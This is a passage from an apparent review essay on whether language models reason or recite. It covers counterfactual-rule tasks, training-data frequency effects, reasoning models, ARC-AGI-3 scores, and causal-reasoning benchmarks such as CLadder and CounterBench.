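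The models' difficulty in changing approach is more informative. Ozeki and colleagues also told the models to judge arguments by plausibility, relevance and common sense. Across all the types of argument where everyday judgement and formal logic disagree, all the models' answers moved towards everyday judgement, but the two GPT-OSS models' answers still matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement.

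## Does success depend on how familiar a task is from training text?

Telling a model to judge by common sense instead of formal logic changes the rules of a familiar task, and some models only partly followed the change. Wu and colleagues had studied this problem more broadly in 2023, testing GPT-4 and three other models of the time on changed-rule versions of 11 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to chess. None of these was a reasoning model, so the scores are out of date, but the method and the arguments about how to interpret it are less dated.

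### Addition in base 9

Addition works the same way in every base, except for the number at which we carry. To add 27 and 36 in base 10, we add 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one ten and three ones. We write 3 and carry 1, then add 2, 3 and 1 to get 6, so the answer is 63. In base 9, the left-hand digit is the number of nines instead of tens. Thirteen is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 64. The same digits give 65 in base 8, 62 in base 11 and 5D in base 16, where D stands for thirteen.

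Wu and colleagues gave the models 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. They left out sums whose answer is the same as in base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction would have scored zero. In the comprehension check, half the questions about the next number required a carry, as when 30 follows 28 in base 9. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Base | No chain of thought | Chain of thought | Chain of thought and 16 examples | Comprehension check |
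|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

The models' accuracy in different bases suggests that a base's frequency in text matters more than its closeness to base 10. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest, so a model adapting its base-10 arithmetic should have done best in them. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 and the other three models all did worst in them. Bases 8 and 16 are further from 10 but appear more often in text because they are common in computing. Wu and colleagues could not confirm this by counting, since they had no access to the training data, but few people would dispute it.

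However, sixteen worked sums raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, and its accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 ended up almost equal. Sixteen examples can't cover the thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 must have had some method for adding in base 9 that it often failed to use without help. Asking for a chain of thought was less reliable, since it lowered the score in base 8 by 22 points.

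### Chess, maps and guitars

GPT-4's scores also fell on other tasks, even when it passed the comprehension check. These are its scores with a chain of thought:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual | Changed | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what a program outputs | Lists count from one, not zero | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
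| Complete a set in the card game SET | The rule for numbers is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Locate objects in a room | North and south swap places | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |

Half the chess openings were legal, so GPT-4's accuracy of 53.6% is barely better than guessing. GPT-4 correctly identified where the knights and bishops now stood but could not use this information to check whether four moves were legal.

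The room task shows that the usual version of a task is not always the most familiar one. In the usual version, north points towards smaller numbers on the vertical axis, as in most image software. Many graph-drawing programs do the opposite, so swapping north and south produces another common layout. PaLM-2 did better after the swap, scoring 95%, up from 84%.

Closeness to standard tuning mattered more for guitar chords. GPT-4 had to give finger positions for chords on guitars in standard and altered tunings. Without a chain of thought, it got 47.5% right in standard tuning and 22.5% in "drop D", a popular alternative. In rare tunings, it scored 11.7% or 18.3% when one string was changed by one note, depending on the string, 7.5% when one string was changed by two notes, and 1.7% when two strings were changed. Frequency can explain the drop D result, but the steady decline among the rare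 tunings looks more like an effect of distance from standard tuning.

### Is the unfamiliar version simply harder?

Wu and colleagues concede that they could not make the two versions of each task exactly equal in difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to have slightly longer answers. But these differences are too small to account for a fall from 100% to 23.4%. GPT-4 also did better in base 16, which has six extra digits, than in base 11.

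The objection is stronger for melodies. GPT-4 had to name a given note of a tune such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", sometimes in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the familiar key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the familiar key first is itself a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned something too closely tied to its training examples. That seems harsh, because a musician who shifts notes correctly understands how keys work.

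People might also do badly in base 9, at least if they had to answer quickly. Wu and colleagues accept this but expect that people could get the sums right with enough time to think and check. They acknowledge that their test may not have given the models the equivalent of that time. Giving GPT-4 more examples, which was one way to make up for this, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Reasoning models provide a better test of this objection.

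Another objection is that the result is obvious, because any learner does best on what it has practised most. Wu and colleagues answer that a good learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in new conditions, just as physicists can calculate what would happen in a universe with different laws.

Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that part of the skill carried over. "Reasoning or Reciting?" therefore doesn't conclude that the models only recited. It argues that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and that a model can do both.

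One of Wu and colleagues' arguments for recitation is doubtful. When sums grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization, since a memorized answer gets no harder as the sum gets longer. But longer sums also give more chances for error. If we treat a four-digit sum as two two-digit sums, GPT-4 should get both halves right 0.386² ≈ 15% of the time in base 9, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation for base 10 gives 0.982² ≈ 96%, so GPT-4 declined more than expected there. GPT-4 also can't have memorized most of the answers, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. It more likely had a well-practised method for base 10 that it could not reliably adapt to base 9.

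### Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

A similar dispute arose over analogies between strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had argued that GPT-3 could solve such problems without training on them. In their *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3's training text could contain similar puzzles, so the model might be reciting answers. They made new versions with shuffled alphabets and larger steps, and GPT-3 did worse on them.

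In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models puzzles with shuffled alphabets and with symbols in place of letters. For example, if the last letter moves forward one place in an alphabet that begins *h q d w m k r*, then *h q d w* changes to *h q d m*. If it moves forward two places, *h d m* changes to *h d r*. The study included comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues, and the models again did worse than with the ordinary alphabet.

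Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new puzzles require counting, which language models are bad at. To move two steps along a shuffled alphabet, a model has to find a letter's position and count from there. GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people did when they let it write and run code to do the counting, but did significantly worse without code.

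The reply makes a convincing case that GPT-4 could find the analogy, since a program for counting letters is useless unless GPT-4 has worked out which letter should change and by how much. But familiarity still affected its success. GPT-4 hardly needs to count in the ordinary alphabet, because its training text contains the letters in that order many times. With a shuffled alphabet it has to count, which it does poorly. Its errors in base 9 could have had a similar cause, since it usually identified correctly when to carry but often failed to complete the sum.

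### Do models do better with common numbers?

None of these studies measured how often anything appears in training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, were able to do so because they chose models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. They counted how often each number appears in it and compared the counts with the models' accuracy in arithmetic. Their main measure was

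Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%

The largest model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With two worked examples in the prompt, it answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly, but Δ was 77.6 points, so it got most products right for the most common numbers and very few for the rarest. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher for multiplying by 24 than for multiplying by 23. On addition questions, it scored 88.2% overall and Δ was only 16.8 points.

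Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had plenty of chances to learn what 23 means. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with either number. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, and 10 × 17 is easier for anyone than 83 × 17, so part of the gap must come from how hard the problems are. This is less of a problem when comparing 23 and 24 because they are so close in size, though 24 is still easier to break into factors.

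The frequency of the numbers hardly mattered when the method was easy enough for GPT-J to learn. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J did this almost perfectly for common and rare numbers alike.

### Which documents does a model draw on?

Familiarity can mean that a model has met the answer before or that it has met the method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities by asking which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. This is a counterfactual question about the model itself, namely how its answer would have differed if a document had counted for more or less in training. Retraining the model for each document would settle the matter but cost far too much, so they used an estimate:

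influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, L is the model's prediction error on the document, and f is the log-probability the model gives its answer. H describes how the slope of the training error changes as the parameters change. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

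Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain, and the mathematical ones included working out (7 − 4) × 7 and finding the slope of a line between two points. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions.

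The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample containing the result of one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents were not among the most influential.

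The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that explained the method in a formula or computer code. A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. The factual questions mostly didn't share influential documents.

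These results are evidence against the simplest version of the pattern-matching hypothesis, in which a model looks up answers it saw in training. They are consistent with a version in which the model learns methods from examples and does best with the methods it has seen most often. But the methods did not seem to transfer widely, because documents that influenced answers to one kind of mathematical question generally did not have a similar influence on answers to another kind. A model might therefore learn addition in base 10 thoroughly and still lack practice in base 9.

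Razeghi and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with these, but GPT-J had to give each product immediately, without writing down intermediate steps. Cohere's models could write down steps, and their questions came from types on which they already scored at least 80%. A model may well rely more on remembered answers when it cannot write out its working.

Ruis and colleagues could analyse only a sample of the training text, so the sample might have missed rare documents that most influenced the answers to the mathematical questions. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant, and because similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly did not produce the same overlap. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning.

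### Rare tasks and reasoning models

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would be sensitive to probability even in tasks where it should be irrelevant. One of their tests used a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns *cat* into *dbu*. Decoding takes the same steps whether the hidden message is a likely sentence or an odd one, but every model they tested decoded likely sentences more accurately. The models were also better at decoding a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than a shift of 12.

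McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They compared common and rare versions of five tasks. In the common version of one task, o1 had to form an acronym from the first letter of each word, and in the rare version it had to use the second letter. Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions, but o1 did about equally well on both. On the acronym task, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

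With scores this high, a difference could remain undetected, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with *i*, which meant comparing later letters. It did substantially better when sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, it decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the hidden message was very likely, but did worse with 12 when the message was less likely. It also wrote much longer chains of thought for the rare ciphers and acronyms, even when its accuracy was the same.

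The message's probability still had a large effect on o1's accuracy on the cipher, which ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Some of this gap may not reflect a failure to reason, because a person decoding a message also notices a wrong letter more easily when the result should be an ordinary sentence. The effect of the shift is harder to explain this way, since the comparison uses messages of similar probability.

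The results for o1 fit Wu and colleagues' suggestion that models might need more time to think. A long chain of thought removed most of the model's disadvantage on rare tasks, except on the hardest problems. But o1 dates from 2024, and researchers have tested later reasoning models on different kinds of unfamiliar rules.

#### Games with changed payoffs

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of two well-known games. The models they tested included the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 with extended thinking on and off.

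In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Georgousis and colleagues had models play 16 rounds of a version in which both players get 4 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. The researchers then replaced either the names of the moves or the payoffs with those of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if the other hunter does the same, so with the new payoffs, defecting is no longer always better.

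Changing only the names made little difference to the stronger models but made Mistral Large, one of the weaker ones, less consistent. Changing the payoffs separated the models more clearly. Many switched to cooperation, the choice that would earn them the most points, but DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4 remained more cautious and often missed the better outcome.

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that more reasoning does not necessarily improve strategy. The same models had also scored below the rest when playing copies of themselves under the usual rules, with totals of about 31 to 49 points, compared with 64 for constant cooperation. But constant defection earns 32 and is the textbook strategy if both players know when the game will end. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. A low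 total can therefore come from careful reasoning about a selfish opponent. Under the Stag Hunt payoffs, choosing the hare is also a reasonable response to distrust, although it could equally be a pattern carried over from the original game.

Rock–Paper–Scissors provides a clearer test, because changing its payoffs produces a game with no famous solution. Normally, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. To avoid giving the opponent an advantage, a player's expected score has to be zero against every move:

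- against rock, 3p − s = 0
- against paper, s − 3r = 0
- against scissors, r − p = 0

In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a skilled player should choose rock and paper 20% of the time each and scissors 60% of the time. Many of the models still chose each move about a third of the time, which is correct for the familiar game. When Georgousis and colleagues changed both the payoffs and which move beats which, some of the models with thinking switched on also became unstable.

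We would expect this from models that recite a known strategy, but the test is imperfect. The models had to choose a move in each round, not calculate the best strategy, and a model that can solve three equations may not do so during a game. We also learn little from total points when a model plays a copy of itself, because whatever one player wins the other loses.

The Stag Hunt is a famous game, so a model could recognize it instead of working out what the payoffs imply. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating unnamed games presented only as tables of payoffs. A model that could handle familiar games solved 34% of the generated games with two moves for each player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Larger games are harder for anyone, but 34% is a poor score on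 the simplest games of this kind.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on games with two or three moves. Its success on unseen games with five to seven moves rose from 2% to 61%, although it still failed on most games with twelve. The model could not have solved the larger games by memorizing the small ones, so it must have learned a method that partly carried over. Its earlier failures seem to reflect a lack of practice more than a fixed limit on what it could learn.

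### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 goes further than changing the rules of a familiar task, since players have to discover the rules themselves. It consists of simple puzzle games on a coloured grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players receive no instructions and aren't told the goal, so they have to try actions, work out what each one does and then plan how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games. They kept most of the games private so that models could not train on them.

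The Foundation had reason to worry about familiarity. Earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles that represent colours as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt had not explained the code. The model had evidently learned it from ARC puzzles in its training data. Training on similar puzzles could therefore partly explain high scores on those tests.

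When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every game in it was one that people could solve without training, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These figures look like total failure partly because of the scoring. For each level a player completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions that a fairly efficient person needed and a is the number the player took. A model that takes five times as many actions as the person gets only 4% for the level. Later levels also count for more, so the first of five contributes just one fifteenth of a game's score. A model that completed only the first level of every game, at five times the human number of actions, would get about 0.27% overall. The launch scores are thus compatible with solving many of the introductory levels clumsily, but not with getting much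 further.

Memory was another part of the problem, because a model that forgets why it made earlier moves will struggle to learn a game's rules, however well it can reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as the game went on. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings.

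The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it receives and remembers, and the standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with an adapted harness, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

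The title of Constantin's article goes too far if it means that the model deserves no credit. Software that only preserves a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, though some harnesses do add it. The Foundation found that a harness designed by researchers who had worked with the public games raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. The standard score is therefore safer to compare across models. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months is too large to be explained by scoring rules or memory settings.

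According to ARC Prize posts that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of the games. One recorded the current level, the direction a central hub was facing, the lengths of various mechanisms and which controls did what. The model was working out the rules of a game that was new to it and using them to plan, which a model limited to repeating common sequences from its training text could not do. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

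Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorizing the solutions, but it can still practice on similar games. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration, and it warns that developers could generate many imitations for training. It made the private games different from the public ones to limit this advantage. If GPT-6 Astra did benefit from such practice, it must have learned something general enough to help with games whose rules it had not seen, much as Nie and colleagues' model learned from small games how to solve larger ones.

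## Can models calculate a counterfactual from a stated causal model?

GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of its games by trial and error. A formal causal problem states what causes what and tests whether a model can carry out Pearl's three steps.

### A patient who recovered

Suppose doctors assign a drug at random. Of all patients, 30% recover whether or not they take it, 40% recover only if they take it, and 30% never recover. One patient took the drug and recovered. What is the chance that she would have recovered without it?

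1. **Abduction.** We use what happened to infer what kind of patient she is. She recovered, so she isn't one of the 30% who never do. She belongs either to the 30% who recover regardless or to the 40% who need the drug.
2. **Action.** We suppose that she did not take the drug and leave everything else about her unchanged.
3. **Prediction.** Without the drug, she recovers only if she is the kind of patient who recovers regardless. The chance of that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%.

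Her recovery is evidence that she isn't one of the patients who can't recover, so her chance of recovering without treatment is higher than the 30% average for untreated patients. An answer of 30% would skip abduction because it ignores that evidence.

Now compare this harmless drug with a double-edged one, which saves some patients and prevents others from recovering:

| | Harmless drug | Double-edged drug |
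|---|---|---|
| Recover regardless | 30% | 0% |
| Recover only if treated | 40% | 70% |
| Recover only if untreated | 0% | 30% |
| Never recover | 30% | 0% |
| **Treated patients who recover** | 70% | 70% |
| **Untreated patients who recover** | 30% | 30% |
| **Chance that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway** | 43% | 0% |

The two drugs would look identical in hospital records and in any experiment, however large, but the answer to the question about our patient is 43% for one and zero for the other.

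Any answer in between is also possible. Let *a* be the share of patients who would recover with or without the drug. Since 70% of treated patients recover, the answer is *a* / 0.7. From the data, we know only that *a* is at most 0.3, because 30% of patients recover untreated and that includes everyone in this group. No experiment could settle the exact value of *a*, but if we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, *a* is exactly 0.3 and the answer is 43%.

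The example illustrates Bareinboim and colleagues' *causal hierarchy theorem*, according to which the answers at one level of the ladder of causation almost never settle all the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The 43% can still be calculated, because the question gave the number of patients of each kind. But the theorem does mean that a fair test has to either state the mechanisms or ask only questions that the stated facts settle.

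### High scores on CLadder

Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind, CLadder, in 2023. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), it has about 10,000 questions covering all three levels of the ladder. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as having a causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects), a formal query, a program that calculates the answer, and a template that turns the problem into English. The answers are all yes or no.

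*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions. The table shows some of the results. *Deterministic counterfactuals* are questions in which fixed rules, not probabilities, determine what would have happened. The *effect on the treated* is the difference a treatment made to the people who received it. *Collider bias* questions test whether a model mistakes a misleading correlation for a cause. For example, talent and good looks may be negatively correlated among film stars because either can make someone famous, although neither affects the other.

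| | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Effect on the treated | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4% | 70.1% | 81.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 88.3% | 69.7% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 99.0% | 100% |

The random forest in the last row is a simple statistical method with no understanding of language. Clarke and colleagues trained it on surface features of the questions, such as their length, the first two probabilities, and whether they contain words like "increase". It still beat every language model that answered without reasoning.

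It could do so because CLadder's templates leave patterns in the questions. Many questions about whether a treatment works give the chance of recovery without it and then with it, and comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. That comparison is the correct method when doctors assign a drug at random. It is the wrong method when something else, such as age, affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, but in CLadder it usually gives the right answer even then.

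Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models have most likely learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The questions have been public since 2023, and another team found that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. Four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions, and above 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000.

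Clarke and colleagues also removed information that the calculation requires. Five leading models scored only 0.6 to 4.2 points lower when the background and the causal graph were deleted. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

This evidence shows that a high CLadder score doesn't require causal reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-5.5 got its score. Someone who understands causes would also guess when the numbers are missing, and could often guess correctly from what the story is about. The probabilities in a question can also reveal much of a deleted graph. For example, recovery rates given by age imply that age matters.

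The detailed scores don't fit the shortcut explanation well. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. Collider bias questions contain the simplest shortcut in CLadder, because the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing *does* or *does not* affect another. The random forest learned this shortcut perfectly, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7%. A model that had learned CLadder's surface patterns should have done best on these questions.

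GPT-5.5's scores on the original releases support the same conclusion. In the easy set, each story's causes always push in the same direction, so recognizing the story is often enough. The hard set reverses those directions. A model that relied on recognizing stories would do well on one set and badly on the other, but GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% and 94.5%. It also scored 95.2% on stories whose causes defy common sense. Fine-tuned language models may learn subtler patterns than a random forest can, so exposure to CLadder could still have helped, but GPT-5.5 must have been using the numbers in the questions.

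Models look much less dependable without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues deleted single words from questions and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times, apparently with reasoning off. It always answered one question correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong. It answered a nearly identical question about different things correctly only 8% of the time. GPT-5.2's average accuracy on this type of question was 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it.

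### Low scores on CounterBench

The same models did no better than random guessing on *CounterBench*, another test with similar wording. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote its 1,200 yes-or-no questions about events with nonsense names, such as "Ziklo", so that stored knowledge would be useless. In a simple question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to V5, which causes Y. The model must then answer, "Would Y occur if not X instead of X?" Without X, none of the later events occur, so the answer is no.

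The other types of question add complications:

- **Joint** questions change two events at once.
- **Nested** questions make one supposition and then another within it.
- **Conditional** questions report that some other event was observed, and the model has to take this into account.
- **Backdoor** questions include an event that influences both X and the later events, so changing X doesn't remove all of its influence.

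Each question involves five to nine events, and exactly half the correct answers are yes. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9%. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.0%.

Chen, Singh and colleagues then tried CausalCoT, a prompt from the CLadder study that has the model extract the causal graph, identify the type of question, write it formally and collect the relevant facts before calculating. GPT-4o rose to 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3 to 74.2%, gains of more than 20 points, while GPT-3.5 improved little. Despite those two gains, they report that the prompt brought little improvement for most models. Of the remaining errors, 86% came from mistakes in working out the consequences rather than from misreading the causal relations.

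The paper's own method, CoIn, guides the model through a search. The model extracts the causal relations, infers the background conditions and makes the counterfactual change. It then works out the consequences one event at a time, checking its progress and backtracking if a line of reasoning looks wrong. With CoIn, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 89.9%. The method involved no extra training, so the model could already perform the individual steps but did not organize them well on its own.

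Surprisingly, then, Clarke and colleagues found that much newer models performed at chance on CounterBench. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with medium reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%. Clarke and colleagues take these results as evidence that models that succeed on CLadder do not necessarily succeed on other causal problems.

GPT-5.5 is probably not worse than GPT-4o at following a chain of causes. A model can also score this close to 50% on a balanced test by giving nearly the same answer every time. In the original study, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question within each of four of the five question types. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers and did not report how many were yes.

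The wording of the questions may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's CounterBench score. "X causes V1" does not strictly mean that V1 can't happen without X, so a cautious reader could decide that the question has no definite answer and then give the same response each time. Researchers could help show whether the problem lies in the reasoning or the question by telling GPT-5.5 that the listed causes are the only ones and giving it CausalCoT's instructions. Until someone tries this, the score is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 can't calculate counterfactuals.

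### Correct formulas that scoring misses

Some tests have underrated models by scoring their answers too rigidly. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the formulas that small models wrote for CLadder questions. In causal formulas, P(recovery | drug) is the share of people taking a drug who recover, and P(recovery | do(drug)) is the share who would recover if doctors gave it to everyone. The two are equal when doctors assign the drug at random. In that case, a model that writes one when the answer key has the other is right, but a program that compares the text will mark it wrong.

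He and colleagues built a checker, DoVerifier, that tries to turn one formula into the other using the ordinary rules of probability and Pearl's three rules for adding, removing or exchanging observations and actions. Each of Pearl's rules applies only if the causal graph meets certain conditions. The checker tries every permitted change to the first formula, then every permitted change to the results, and so on. It accepts the formula if it can reach the other one within 20 steps.

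When answers were graded with DoVerifier instead of text matching, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 58% to 94%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 57% to 73%. Two models trained to follow instructions gained only 2 to 4 points, because they already wrote their formulas in the expected form. The higher figures may slightly overstate accuracy, since DoVerifier can use a causal graph that the model itself produced, and a formula might fit a mistaken graph.

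DoVerifier also cannot express the question about the recovered patient, because its formulas cover only observations and actions. That question combines what happened to her under treatment with what would have happened without it. The results therefore show hidden ability on the lower two levels of the ladder, but not on counterfactuals.

Rigid comparison causes a related problem when researchers ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, studied questions that can have several equally good answers, such as which factors a researcher should hold fixed to isolate a drug's effect. If a model gives four valid answers 15% of the time each and one invalid answer 40% of the time, researchers will tend to keep the invalid answer even though the model answers correctly 60% of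 the time.

In 39% of the cases where a small model produced at least one valid answer, its most common answer was invalid. Checking each answer against the causal graph led to the right choice 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting. Most of the chosen answers were still wrong, so these models had real difficulties in addition to being scored unfairly.

### Which stage goes wrong?

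A wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, a study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, divided the task into four stages:

1. identify the relevant variables
2. draw the causal graph
3. identify what the question changes
4. work out the consequences

At each stage, they gave the model the correct results from earlier stages, so that early mistakes could not lower later scores. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on problems from 11 existing datasets of text, images, arithmetic and code.

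In one of their examples, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied for five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The task is to work out what she would have scored with tutoring. Family income could affect both tutoring and results, while study time is a *mediator*, a step through which tutoring has part of its effect. In the worked answer, tutoring would have raised her study time to nine hours a week and her score to 85.

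The models drew graphs well, mostly scoring above 90 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missing and incorrect items. They were also good at identifying the change, but had more trouble finding the variables, especially mediators, and working out the consequences. GPT-5's average scores, calculated from the published results, were about 74 for mediators and 77 for final outcomes. Its outcome scores ranged from 88.0 on short "what if" questions to 69.4 on a set of programming tasks.

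These errors occur at the same stage as in CounterBench, where models usually had the causal relations right and then drew the wrong conclusion. But some of the answers arguably shouldn't count as errors. In one example, the graph shows that tutoring affects study time, but not that it adds four hours, so a model can't calculate a score of 85 from the graph alone. In another, someone collapses while running a marathon, and the expected mediator is dehydration. Yang and colleagues counted "overexertion" as a mistake caused by overthinking, though it is at least as natural an answer.

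The student example also leaves out the hardest part of our drug problem. It states her family's income, so the model does not have to infer an unobserved background factor from her original result.

### Programs with a hidden value

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many earlier tests, including CounterBench, can be solved without abduction because the questions reveal everything relevant. A model can change the input and calculate forwards. They therefore wrote short computer programs with a hidden value that the model has to infer.

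One of their programs takes an input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, it returns x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

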